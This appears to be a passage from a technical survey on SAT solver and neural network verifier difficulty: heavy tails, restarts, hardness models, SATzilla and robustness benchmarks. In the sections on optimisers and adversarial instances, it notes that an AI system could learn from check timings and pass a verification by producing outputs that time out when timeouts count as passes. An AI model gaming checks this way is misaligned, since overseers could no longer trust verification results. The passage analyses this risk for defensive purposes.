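Community structure is a looser idea, in which variables form groups, called communities, with many edges inside each group and few between groups. The modularity of a division into communities is the share of edges that fall inside them minus the share expected if the edges were random. A formula's modularity is that of its best division, and values near 1 mean well-separated communities. The Louvain method, a fast heuristic, can find good divisions before the solver runs. Industrial formulas tend to have high modularity and random ones low, and several studies found that solvers are faster on formulas with high modularity.

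But highly modular formulas can still be hard. If we make 100 copies of a hard formula, each with its own variables, and treat each copy as a community, the modularity is at least 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. Deciding the whole collection is as hard as deciding the original. Mull and colleagues used a construction of this kind to prove that SAT stays NP-hard on highly modular formulas. They also proved that, with high probability, unsatisfiable random formulas generated to have communities need exponentially long resolution proofs. This second theorem covers only formulas with very few communities, fewer than about n^(1/10), but their experiments suggest that it holds for many more.

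Li and colleagues responded by dividing the communities repeatedly until none split further. The resulting hierarchy can expose a hard core that a single division would hide inside one large community. Among 10,869 formulas, the industrial ones typically had small communities at the bottom level and few edges between communities. A statistical model based on these features explained 83% of the variation in the logarithm of running time, but only 48% for cryptographic formulas. Before fitting the model, Li and colleagues removed every formula that had hit the 5,000-second time limit, although these timeouts are what a user would most want to predict.

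They also generated formulas, varying one feature at a time. Enlarging the bottom-level communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across benchmarks, although the generated formulas differ from industrial ones in several known ways. Even the refined measure has counterexamples. Li and colleagues constructed formulas that have good values on several combinations of these features but still require resolution proofs of superpolynomial length.

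Neither treewidth nor community structure accounts for negations, because the graph omits them. In a Horn formula, each clause has at most one variable without a "not". Filling in forced values is enough to decide such a formula, however complex its graph. Gomes and Walsh point out that an arbitrary formula can have exactly the same graph and be much harder.

### Heavy-tailed running times

The same solver can also take very different amounts of time on a single instance. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, modified several backtracking solvers to choose at random between variables that looked about equally promising, and ran them thousands of times on the same problem. One problem was an 11 × 11 grid with 30% of its cells filled in, which the solver had to complete so that each of 11 symbols appeared once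 in every row and column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks.

Those unfinished runs alone bring the mean to at least 500 backtracks, or 500 times the median. Someone who timed 100 runs would have a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of seeing no unfinished runs, and their average would then omit the runs that contribute most to the true mean.

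A larger sample doesn't fix this quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability that a run takes more than x steps falls off only as a power of x:

P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α), with 0 < α < 2.

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Gomes and colleagues estimated α at 0.466 for the grid, and between 0.10 and 0.67 across all the problems they list. Real search trees are finite, so the true mean is finite too, but the sample average can keep rising over a very large number of runs. At α = 0.466, ten times as many runs typically make the average about 14 times larger.

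The likely cause is early mistakes. If the solver sets a few critical variables correctly at the start, the rest are easy to set. If it sets one of them wrongly, it may search an exponentially large part of the tree that contains no solution before it revisits the choice. Williams and colleagues proved that sufficiently small backdoors produce heavy tails in their model of a solver, so the same structure makes very short runs possible and very long ones common.

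Solvers can avoid very long runs by giving up early and starting again with new random choices. On a delivery-planning problem, an attempt limited to 16 backtracks succeeded about 0.9% of the time. At that rate, finding a solution should take around 110 attempts and 1,800 backtracks on average, and Gomes and colleagues measured 1,861 backtracks. With a limit of 128,000 backtracks per attempt, the average was over 300,000. Restarts cut the time from 108 minutes for the original solver to 95 seconds. They also remove the heavy tail of run times, because if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that r attempts all fail is (1 − p)ʳ, which shrinks exponentially as r grows. Wörz and Lorenz later proved that restarts are useful for long-tailed algorithms in general. Modern solvers restart routinely and keep learned clauses from one attempt to the next.

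Restarts give a solver more chances at a lucky short run, so they help less when run time depends little on luck. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails in run times on problems without a solution, where the solver has to rule out every possibility. By analogy, random restarts should help a neural network verifier find a violating input more than they help it prove that none exists.

A timeout can become a silent failure if a team plans around a misleadingly low average runtime and then records unfinished checks as passed.

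### Small formulas that defeat clause learning

By the pigeonhole principle, 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 20. A formula stating that they can has one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, 420 in total. One set of clauses requires every pigeon to be in some hole, and another forbids two pigeons from sharing one. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution has no short way to express "at most 20 pigeons fit", so a proof has to rule out arrangements of particular pigeons in particular holes, and there are exponentially many.

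The same formula can arise in ordinary work, such as a rota with 21 shifts and 20 people who can each take only one shift. A practical problem can therefore include a part that no resolution-based solver can handle at scale.

Other counting formulas are hard at even smaller sizes. *Long Proofs of (Seemingly) Simple Formulas*, by Mikša and Nordström, tested a family developed by Ivor Spence and Allen Van Gelder. One such formula has 105 variables, split in two different ways into 25 groups of four and one group of five. The first split requires at least two true variables in each group of four and three in the group of five, for a total of at least 53. The second split requires at least 53 false variables in the same way. The formula is unsatisfiable because meeting both requirements would take 106 variables. Random formulas of this type became infeasible for clause-learning solvers at slightly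 over 100 variables. Sat4j, which can detect such constraints and count, proved the 105-variable formula unsatisfiable in less than a second.

Mikša and Nordström were surprised to find that the hardest formulas in these experiments were a regular variant that has short resolution proofs. The solvers failed to find these proofs, but became much faster when given a good order in which to set the variables. Pigeonhole formulas are hard for a different reason, which is that they have no short resolution proofs. The user sees only a timeout in both cases. More time or a better variable order may help when a short proof exists, but pigeonhole formulas need a solver that uses a different proof method.

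### Phase transitions in structured problems

Random 3-SAT is hardest at a critical density, which a user might hope to avoid. More structured problems also have transitions. When Gomes and colleagues varied how much of a grid was already filled in, problems changed from almost always solvable to almost never solvable at about 42%, where the hardest ones also occurred. That figure held for grids of up to about 20 × 20, but for larger grids the transition point seemed to depend on size.

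Changing how clauses are generated also moves the transition. Kambhampati and Liu (2013), in *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems*, generated some formulas in which variables that had already appeared were more likely to appear again, and others in which clauses mostly drew on one neighbourhood of variables. Both kinds reached the transition at a lower density than uniformly random formulas. This was a small school project with a home-made solver, so it is weak evidence for the direction of the shift.

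Li and colleagues consider satisfiability thresholds poorly defined for industrial formulas, because these formulas don't come from a single distribution whose density one could vary. Difficulty may also peak without a well-defined threshold. Gomes and Walsh describe grid problems made by erasing cells from a completed grid, so that every instance has a solution. These problems still have a hardest region, which coincides with a rapid change in the share of variables that take the same value in every solution. Clause density alone is therefore a poor warning sign outside the random formulas for which researchers measured it.

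### Instances from trained networks and from optimisers

Li and colleagues expect industrial formulas to have a hierarchy of communities because people build systems out of modules. Training does not impose a modular design on a neural network. In a fully connected network, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, so the corresponding graph has no obvious small communities. Solvers' success on industrial formulas would carry over to trained networks only if those networks had some other structure that a verifier could exploit.

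Small backdoors are one possible explanation. Many networks use units that output either zero or their input unchanged. Once a verifier knows which of the two each unit does, checking a linear property is a linear programming problem, which is solvable in polynomial time. The units whose behaviour isn't settled by quick bounds on their inputs therefore form a strong backdoor, with linear programming as the sub-solver. Unlike the size of most backdoors in SAT, the number of these units can be counted in advance. Twenty unsettled units would require at most about a million linear programs, and 60 at most about 10¹⁸. These limits follow from the definition of a backdoor, but whether the count predicts how long real verifiers take is an empirical question.

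The verifier's search heuristics would also have to suit the new instances. Gomes and Walsh report experiments in which adding a little randomness to a structured problem was enough to mislead a solver's heuristics. So a distribution shift can impair a solver even when most of the original structure remains.

An optimiser that searches for hard cases is a more serious threat, because it changes the instances in response to the solver. Small changes may be enough. In Li and colleagues' generator, adding five variables per community turned a solving time of seconds into a timeout. Cryptographic formulas are perhaps the closest existing example, since they encode the problem of inverting functions designed to be hard to invert. Li and colleagues' model also made its worst predictions on this category, and no experiment has yet explained why these formulas are hard for clause-learning solvers.

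Random choices inside the solver offer some protection. Gomes and Walsh argue that an opponent may be able to construct an input that defeats one fixed search order, but that it is harder to defeat an order the solver picks at random. This protection fails if the opponent can reach instances like the pigeonhole formulas, which have no short proof under any order. An optimiser can then pass the check by making its output hard to verify if a timeout counts as a pass, but it gains nothing from this if a timeout counts as a rejection.

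## How well can a solver's difficulty be predicted from the instance?

No single measure of structure reliably predicts how long a SAT solver will take. An empirical hardness model combines many such measures. It is fitted statistically to one solver's past runs and estimates the running time on a new instance from features that are quick to compute. With good enough estimates, a user could tell before starting a solver that it will probably time out. In *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems*, Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues (2014) review over a decade of their work on these models, covering four NP-complete problems, more than 50 solvers and more than 30 instance distributions.

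### How the models are built

The builder first chooses an instance distribution, usually a large set of benchmark problems, and runs the solver on every instance to record its running time. A separate program then computes the features of each instance. Leyton-Brown and colleagues defined 138 features for SAT.

The simplest features of an instance are its number of variables, number of clauses and clause density. Other features measure the share of Horn clauses, or compare how often each variable appears with and without a "not". Graph statistics describe, for example, how many clauses each variable appears in and how much this varies between variables.

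Another group of features comes from a linear relaxation, which lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1. The clause "x or not y" becomes the inequality x + (1 − y) ≥ 1, and the whole formula becomes a linear program, which is quick to solve. One feature is the distance from the linear program's solution to the nearest point where every variable is 0 or 1.

Probing features come from running solvers briefly. A short local search might give the average number of clauses it satisfied, and a short tree search might give the number of values each guess forces.

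Donald Knuth's tree-size estimate uses random probes to approximate the number of dead ends in the full search tree. A probe starts at the root and picks branches at random until it reaches a contradiction. If that takes d choices, the estimate is 2ᵈ dead ends. Suppose a tree has three dead ends, one after a single choice and two after two choices. Half of the probes give 2 and half give 4, so the average is 3, the correct number. This works for every such tree, because a probe reaches a given dead end at depth d with probability 2⁻ᵈ and then counts it as 2ᵈ. But the average may take a great many probes to settle. If most of the tree lies behind 20 particular choices, only about one probe in a million gets there, and the rest make the tree look small.

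The last step is to fit a formula that turns the features into a prediction. The version that Leyton-Brown and colleagues used for many years is a linear regression on the features x₁, x₂, … and their pairwise products:

log₁₀(running time) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

The logarithm matters because running times on a single benchmark can range from a hundredth of a second to many minutes, and without it the slowest few runs would dominate the fit. A small penalty on large weights (ridge regression) keeps the result stable when features overlap. The program adds features one at a time, picking whichever most improves the predictions. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) report in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* that five to ten features often predict as well as the full set.

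### Runs that hit the time limit

Some training runs reach the time limit, so nobody knows how long they would have taken. Dropping them means the model learns only from the easier instances. Recording them as if they had finished at the limit makes hard instances look easier than they are. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) reports that both shortcuts gave significantly worse predictions than Schmee and Hahn's 1979 method.

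That method first fits a model using the limit as the running time of each unfinished run. It then uses the model to estimate each of those running times, given that the run took longer than the limit. It replaces the limit with these estimates, refits the model, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. For example, suppose the limit is 1,200 seconds, the model predicts exactly that for an unfinished run, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log₁₀ scale. The average of the upper half of that distribution is 0.4 above the prediction, so the method replaces 1,200 seconds with about 3,000.

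The result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution beyond the limit, where there is no data. If the unfinished runs instead followed the heavy-tailed distribution that Gomes and colleagues measured on their 11 × 11 grid, the average excess would be 0.93 on the same scale, and the replacement value would be about 10,000 seconds.

Later work borrows more from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that estimates lifespans when some of the people studied are still alive. *Run2Survive* (2020) uses it to estimate a separate distribution of running times for each solver and instance. *Bayes DistNet* (2020) trains a neural network to predict such distributions. In the fitting, a finished run contributes the probability density at its running time, and one stopped at the time limit contributes the probability of exceeding that limit. A distribution is more useful for a warning system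 than a single predicted time because it gives the chance of a timeout.

None of these corrections helps with instances that are missing from the data. Xu and colleagues collected 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions and ran seven solvers on them. For about 32% of the formulas, no solver succeeded within 1,200 seconds, and they dropped these formulas from the data, much as Li and colleagues dropped their timeouts. Dropping them does no harm when choosing between the seven solvers, since no choice would have helped, but it does harm when predicting timeouts.

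### Accuracy on random formulas

Leyton-Brown and colleagues tested the regression on random 3-SAT formulas with 400 variables, using march_hi, a leading solver for such formulas. Even at a fixed density of 4.26, the running times differed by a factor of more than 100.

They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error of the predicted log₁₀ running time. An error of 1 means that predictions are typically off by a factor of 10. On new formulas with densities from 3.26 to 5.26, the error was 0.31, or a factor of about two. With the density fixed at 4.26, it was 0.56, or a factor of about 3.6. The second result is more impressive because density cannot help to distinguish these formulas.

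Individual predictions can miss by much more than the typical error. If errors in the log10 of runtime are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one prediction in 20 is off by more than a factor of ten. With a time limit of 1,200 seconds, a formula predicted to take 300 seconds would have about an 11% chance of timing out. To bring that risk below 1%, the predicted time would have to be under about 80 seconds.

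Predictions were considerably better for unsatisfiable formulas, where the time depends largely on the size of the search tree, than for satisfiable ones, where the solver may find a solution early or late. Leyton-Brown and colleagues fitted a separate model for each kind and found that one feature was enough for good predictions. For unsatisfiable formulas, that feature was Knuth's estimate of the search tree's size, and for satisfiable ones, it was the average number of clauses that a short local search satisfied.

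Using the separate models on a new formula requires predicting whether it is satisfiable. A classifier trained on the same features was correct for 86% of formulas at a density of 4.26, where about half have a solution. Leyton-Brown and colleagues then trained a much simpler rule, with only two yes/no questions, on formulas with 100 variables. Its accuracy stayed above 65% on formulas with up to 600 variables, a size that takes about a day to solve, and they found no evidence that accuracy fell with size. However, they generated many new formulas of each size and used them to rescale the features. This requires access to the distribution of the new instances, which a user facing an unexpected change doesn't have.

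Satisfiability predictions that are 86% accurate are useful as an input to a runtime prediction, but using them as the answer to the formula would cause a silent failure 14% of the time. Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *GraphBench* that many neural networks that predict satisfiability have this defect, since they can be wrong and often provide neither a valid assignment nor a proof.

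### Industrial and mixed instances

Real benchmarks contain many kinds of problem, and a single regression formula fits them poorly. Leyton-Brown and colleagues came to prefer random forests for such data. A regression tree sorts instances by a series of tests on their features, such as whether the density is above 4.1, and predicts the average of the training instances in the same group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees that differ because of random choices in training. The table gives the error of both methods on new instances, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

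| Solver and instances | Regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSat on SAT competition formulas (industrial, handmade and random combined) | 0.95 (8.9) | 0.55 (3.5) |
| Concorde on random travelling salesperson problems | 0.41 (2.6) | 0.45 (2.8) |
| CPLEX on a broad mix of integer programming problems | 1.1 (13) | 0.72 (5.2) |
| CPLEX on a model of woodpecker conservation | 0.20 (1.6) | 0.03 (1.07) |

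The last two rows both use CPLEX, but the forest's typical error falls from a factor of five to 7% when all the instances come from one application. A user whose instances all come from one source may therefore get much better predictions than these general benchmarks suggest, but could also lose more accuracy if the source changes.

GraphBench, a collection of prediction tasks for neural networks that take graphs as input, provides a more recent comparison. Its SAT section has 107,866 formulas and eleven solvers. Stoll and colleagues trained several graph networks to predict running times directly from a formula's graph, and compared them with standard methods that use an updated version of the hand-made features described above. For Kissat, which won the 2024 SAT Competition, the best network had an error of 0.51, against 0.64 with the hand-made features. The best network also had a lower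 error for the other three solvers they tested, by 0.05 to 0.13.

This is weaker evidence for graph networks than it seems. Stoll and colleagues tested 14 combinations of network and graph type on each of the four solvers. Of the 56 results, only 10 beat the hand-made features, and several had errors above 1. The best combination for Kissat was among the worse choices for a closely related solver. The networks also ran out of memory on all but the smallest formulas, which have at most 3,000 variables and 15,000 clauses. The errors aren't directly comparable with those from 2014, because GraphBench counts a timeout as ten times the time limit. Still, after ten years of new methods, the typical error on mixed SAT formulas is not much below a factor of three.

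### SATzilla

The best-known use of hardness models is choosing a solver, which doesn't require accurate predictions. Xu and colleagues compared seven SAT solvers and found that their strengths differed widely. Of the formulas that at least one of the seven could solve, Kcnfs06 solved 81% of the random ones but 13% of the industrial ones, while Eureka solved 40% and 84%. The researchers' program, SATzilla, predicts how long each solver would take on a new formula and runs the one with the shortest predicted time.

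SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, which solves many easy formulas. A single solver settled almost half of the random formulas within five seconds each. SATzilla then spends up to 60 seconds computing 48 features, leaving out the linear relaxation because it takes too long. If it can't compute the features, it uses a backup solver chosen in advance, and if the selected solver crashes, it moves on to the next best. SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. Later versions stopped predicting runtimes and learned directly which solver to choose.

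The competition tested how well SATzilla ranked solvers on formulas that the designers had not picked, but not how accurately it predicted their runtimes. A model that underestimates every solver's runtime by a factor of ten can still rank the solvers correctly. A bad prediction also wastes SATzilla's time without producing a wrong answer, because the selected solver still has to find a solution or prove that there is none. But if a user relies on the prediction itself, for example to decide that a check will finish before a deadline, a bad prediction can lead to a wrong decision.

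### Using predictions to find harder instances

Hardness models can also help find instances on which a solver is slow. Programs that generate test problems have adjustable settings, which most users leave at their defaults. Leyton-Brown and colleagues draw the settings at random, generate many instances, and select each with probability proportional to its predicted running time. An instance predicted to take 100 seconds is 100 times as likely to be selected as one predicted to take a second. When hard instances are rare, this would take too many samples, so they use a second model, which predicts running time from the settings alone, to sample more often from settings likely to produce hard instances. They adjust the selection probabilities to remove the bias this introduces.

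They applied this to combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of goods and the task is to find the most valuable set of bids that don't overlap. The average running time rose by up to a factor of 100, and many of the instances were much harder than any they had seen under the default settings. A solver's average time on a standard generator may therefore be a poor guide to its time on other instances that the same generator can produce.

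This approach can only find instances that the model predicts are hard. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) uses no pre-trained hardness model. Instead, a general-purpose optimiser proposes a formula, a set of solvers runs on it, and the optimiser uses the measured time to choose the next formula. The formulas had 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, a density of 5, and each was scored by the time of the fastest of three solvers. A typical random formula of this kind took about 0.01 seconds, and the hardest in a random search of at least 100,000 took 0.07. The optimiser found one that took 12 seconds. When Fravel and colleagues also let the number of clauses vary, the hardest random formula took 0.47 seconds, so the optimiser's best still took 26 times as long.

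A fourth solver, march, which the optimiser had not targeted, solved the 12-second formula in 0.63 seconds. Running a second solver that works differently therefore gives some protection against an adversarial instance, but much less if the adversary knows about that solver. In another search, Fravel and colleagues included march in a set of four, and the optimiser found a formula that took all four at least 1.36 seconds, more than 130 times as long as a typical random formula by the same measure.

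The optimiser needed only many thousands of running-time measurements. It used no theory of what makes formulas hard and had no access to the solvers' code. An AI system would get the same information from a verification process that let it submit outputs repeatedly and see how long each check takes.

### Predictions outside the training data

A random forest predicts averages of training values, so it can never predict a time outside the range of its training data. A forest trained on the random formulas of density 5 could not have predicted more than 0.07 seconds for the 12-second formula, whatever features it used. If the longest time in the training data is 1,200 seconds, a forest will predict at most 1,200 seconds for a formula that would take a year.

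Regression formulas can predict runtimes beyond the training range, but not reliably. On mixed benchmarks, Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that regression occasionally made catastrophic errors, which is one reason they recommend forests. In a warning system, however, such errors can be easier to notice. A user can see that a prediction of a billion seconds is absurd and investigate, whereas a forest's prediction of 900 seconds looks normal even when the instance is unlike anything in the training data. The survival methods ease this problem because a fitted distribution can give some probability to times beyond the limit, but how much again depends on the distribution's assumed shape.

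Missing features can hide an unusual instance in the same way. When a feature can't be computed, Hutter and colleagues substitute its average value from the training data. This rarely matters on ordinary benchmarks, but when an instance is so unusual that the feature program crashes or times out, the substituted average hides what is unusual about it. SATzilla switches to a backup solver instead, which is safer. A warning system could go further and treat the failure as a warning.

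The reported accuracies all come from test instances drawn from the same collection as the training instances. Overlap between the two sets can inflate these accuracies. Xu and colleagues kept repeated entries for formulas that had appeared in several competitions and then split the collection at random, so copies of one formula could end up in both the training and the test set. A random split also puts closely related formulas, such as two from the same hardware design, in both sets.

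The drop in accuracy on instances unlike the training data is better documented for predictions of satisfiability than for predictions of solving time. Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025), in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, trained graph networks on sets in which half the formulas were satisfiable, so guessing would score 50%. A network trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables was about 95% accurate on new ones of the same size. On formulas of the same type with 40 to 100 variables, its accuracy was between 65% and 74%, depending on the training set, and with 100 to 200 variables it was between 54% and 59%. On other types of problem, a second network was still about 90% accurate for random 3-SAT but did little better than guessing for graph colouring.

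In another experiment, Fu and colleagues took clauses that a solver had learned while working on each training formula and added them to that formula. This increased the number of clauses by only about 16% and did not change which assignments were solutions. The network trained on these formulas was 99.9% accurate on random 3-SAT formulas with such clauses added, but 50% accurate without them. It had evidently learned to read the answer from the solver's clauses instead of from the problem, which the first test alone would not have revealed.

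*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) presents a test that exposes such shortcuts in predictions of solver performance. It studies programs that search for the lowest point of a numerical function by trying inputs. Some of these programs use only the ranking of the values they find. Replacing every value v with, say, v³ changes many features of the function but not the ranking, so such a program searches exactly as before, and a good prediction of its performance should stay the same.

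One model for predicting how often one solver would beat another explained 85% of the variation on ordinary test functions, but only 23% after the functions' values were transformed. A model restricted to features that the transformation doesn't change explained 45% in both tests, so the extra features improved predictions on the ordinary functions but worsened them on the transformed ones. Training on transformed examples helped, but it reduced the share explained on the original functions by up to 31 percentage points.

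These programs are not SAT solvers, so the numbers don't apply to them, but a similar test could. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. Rounding aside, a verifier that bounds each unit's output has the same problem to solve. If a model's prediction of verification time changes after this rescaling, the model is relying on something irrelevant.

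### Estimates made while the solver runs

Another way to reduce the dependence on training data is to observe the solver as it runs. In *Online Estimation of SAT Solving Runtime*, Haim and Walsh (2009) ran the solver MiniSat for a while, for example for 2,000 backtracks, and recorded quantities such as the depth of the search, the length of the learned clauses and how far the solver jumped back after each contradiction. They then used regression to predict the total number of contradictions the solver would encounter. Since MiniSat restarts often, the method can also make a new prediction at each restart and use the earlier ones as features, which improved accuracy slightly.

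Satisfiable formulas were again harder to predict. Haim and Walsh tested how useful the estimates were by starting two versions of MiniSat on each formula and stopping the one predicted to need more search. Compared with picking a version at random, this method cut the total search effort on satisfiable formulas by 10% to 17%, while a perfect choice would have cut it by 41% to 67%. On unsatisfiable formulas the method increased the effort slightly, although a perfect choice would have saved at most 17%.

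The regression still had to learn from other formulas of the same type. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) avoids this by fitting a curve to the log of the run in progress. A solver for integer programming keeps a list of open subproblems and a gap between the best solution found and the best that could still exist. The method estimates the final number of subproblems as

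n + u × xᵍ,

where n is the number processed so far, u the number still open, and g the remaining gap. It chooses the growth rate x that makes the estimates from different moments of the run agree best. Multiplying the remaining subproblems by the recent time per subproblem gives the time left.

This estimate uses no training set, so unrepresentative training data can't distort it, but it can be wrong if the search doesn't grow in the assumed way. To guard against this, the method accepts an estimate only if the run has already used at least half of the predicted total time. Otherwise, it fits the curve again to other points from the log. If every fit fails, it assigns a fixed, very long time. This last rule is a good model for a warning system because a failed prediction then counts as a warning. Since a reliable estimate becomes available only halfway through the run, it can't help someone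 decide whether to start, though it can still help them stop a hopeless run or plan for a timeout.

### Running time and correctness

All these methods predict running time, so they can only warn of timeouts. That is most of the warning that users of a complete, bug-free solver need. But an incomplete or buggy solver can return a wrong answer quickly, so a short predicted time is no evidence that the answer will be right.

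An instance's difficulty for a solver may not predict whether another kind of system gets it wrong. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) tested whether language models make more mistakes on formulas that are harder for a SAT solver. On the formulas and models in the study, neither clause density nor the number of contradictions the solver ran into reliably predicted the models' accuracy. Rewording problems without changing their logic sharply altered one model's verdicts. Someone who sends "easy" formulas to a language model and "hard" ones to a solver would therefore be relying on a measure that doesn't reliably predict the model's errors.

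Hutter and colleagues note that models that predict running time can also predict any other performance measure observed in a single run, and they cite work that predicted a planner's chance of success from features of the planning problem. Training data is harder to get for silent failures. Timing a run shows whether it finished, but a run that finished with a wrong answer would be recorded as a success. To train a model that predicts wrong answers, researchers first have to identify past wrong answers by checking certificates, comparing several solvers or testing on instances with known answers.

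Even with perfect labels, there may be too few failures to learn from. If a solver gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 runs, a collection the size of SATzilla's would contain about 0.5 wrong answers on average. Developers can get more examples by planting bugs or by searching for instances that trigger existing ones, but the failures that occur in use may differ from those the model was trained on.

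## What makes a neural network hard to verify, and can timeouts be foreseen?

Of the three tools, neural network verifiers are the most similar to SAT solvers, so researchers can use them to test directly what the SAT results only suggest. Most of the tests concern local robustness, the property that small changes to an input never change the class a network assigns to it.

A classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each class k and picks the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an input whose correct class is y, and let the allowed inputs be all those that differ from x₀ by at most ε in every coordinate. For an image, no pixel may change by more than ε. These inputs form a box, and ε is its radius. The margin at an input x is the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

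μ(x) = min over k ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)).

The network is robust at x₀ if μ(x) > 0 for every x in the box. An input in the box with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample. The exact robustness radius is the distance from x₀ to the nearest counterexample.

### Turning a formula into a network

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. The proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying such networks is NP-complete turns logical formulas into networks. The rota formula shows how this works. Let a, b and c be inputs that can take any value from 0 to 1, and give each clause one unit:

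- a or b: ReLU(1 − a − b)
- not a, or c: ReLU(a − c)
- not b, or not c: ReLU(b + c − 1)

When the inputs are 0 or 1, each unit outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. But all three units also output 0 when a, b and c are ½, which is not a true/false assignment. Two more units per variable fix this by computing ReLU(a) − 2 × ReLU(a − ½), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If the margin is the sum of the clause units' outputs and these new terms, it is zero at the satisfying assignments and positive everywhere else in the box. The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be a fast SAT solver.

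The sat-relu benchmark uses a similar encoding, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It has 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and densities between 1 and 5. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the designer knew which ones. Three verifiers decided all 100 correctly. A fourth, PyRAT, found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the unsatisfiable ones. A fifth, nnenum, found 35 counterexamples and also proved 9. For these two tools, proving that no counterexample exists was much harder than finding one, as the analogy with SAT predicts. The three perfect scores are weaker evidence, because modern SAT solvers can easily solve random formulas of this size.

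### Interval bounds and case splits

A network with one input and two hidden units shows where the work comes from. Let x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, so that x ranges from −1 to 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5).

The correct class scores h₁ + 0.2 and the only other class scores h₂, so the margin is h₁ − h₂ + 0.2. Since h₂ is never larger than h₁, the margin is always at least 0.2 and the network is robust.

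Interval bounds, the quickest method, compute a separate range for each unit. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The worst combination, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, gives a lower bound of −0.3. No input produces that combination, but interval bounds ignore that both units depend on the same x. A tighter method bounds each unit's output with straight lines. For example, h₂ is at most (x + 1)/4 on this range, which raises the lower bound to −0.05. That is still too low for a proof.

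Both units are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be negative or positive within the box, so each can be off or on. Branch-and-bound picks an unstable unit, treats "off" and "on" as separate cases, and computes new bounds for each. With interval bounds, it proceeds as follows:

| Case | Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Lower bound on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.3 |
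| Unit 1 off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Unit 1 on | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both on | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 |

The second, fourth and fifth rows together cover the whole box, and their bounds are all positive, which completes the proof. Straight-line bounds would have made the second split unnecessary.

Difficulty depends on the radius as well as the network. At ε = 0.4, the second unit is always off and the first interval bound is 0.2, so the same network needs no splits.

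### Unstable units and network size

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gave early evidence that the number of unstable units in a network predicts solving time better than the network's size does. The verifier translated each network into an integer program, with a 0/1 variable for each unstable unit and none for the stable ones. Two of the networks tested, both for recognising handwritten digits, had the same architecture, with 4,804 units. One had 121 unstable units on average and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network was ten times larger but had 312 unstable units and took 46 seconds.

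The count is still an imperfect guide. A network with only 500 units, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. One likely reason is that quick bounds ruled out none of the nine rival classes in advance, but ruled out about seven in the network that took 46 seconds.

Of the two networks with the same architecture, developers trained the one that was faster to verify to improve a provable bound on its worst-case error. They trained the slower one on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. Developers can therefore make a network easier to verify, but sometimes with a large loss of accuracy. For the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, which had 107,496 units, verification hit the time limit on only 0.31% of images, but the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images.

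### Networks that are robust by construction

For most trained networks, nobody knows whether the network is robust until a verifier finds the answer, so a wrong verdict can go unnoticed. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with VeriStress-GT, a set of methods for building networks whose robustness follows from their design.

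One method uses pairs of units with the inputs

γ + w·(x − x₀) and γ − w·(x − x₀),

where w is a list of weights and γ is a positive constant. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The network takes the larger output of each pair, and the correct class's score is the smallest of these values. All rivals score 0, so the margin is at least γ for every possible input. But if γ is less than ε times the sum of the absolute weights, both units in the pair are unstable, and interval bounds allow both to be off at once.

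Another method computes the exact robustness radius by integer programming and then sets ε slightly below it. The researchers used nine methods to build 225 instances and ran five leading verifiers on each, mostly with a 600-second limit. The table shows how many instances each verifier proved robust. A dash means the verifier could not process that type of network.

| Construction (instances) | Why the class cannot change | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
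|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive pairs (14) | At least one unit in each pair is always on | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
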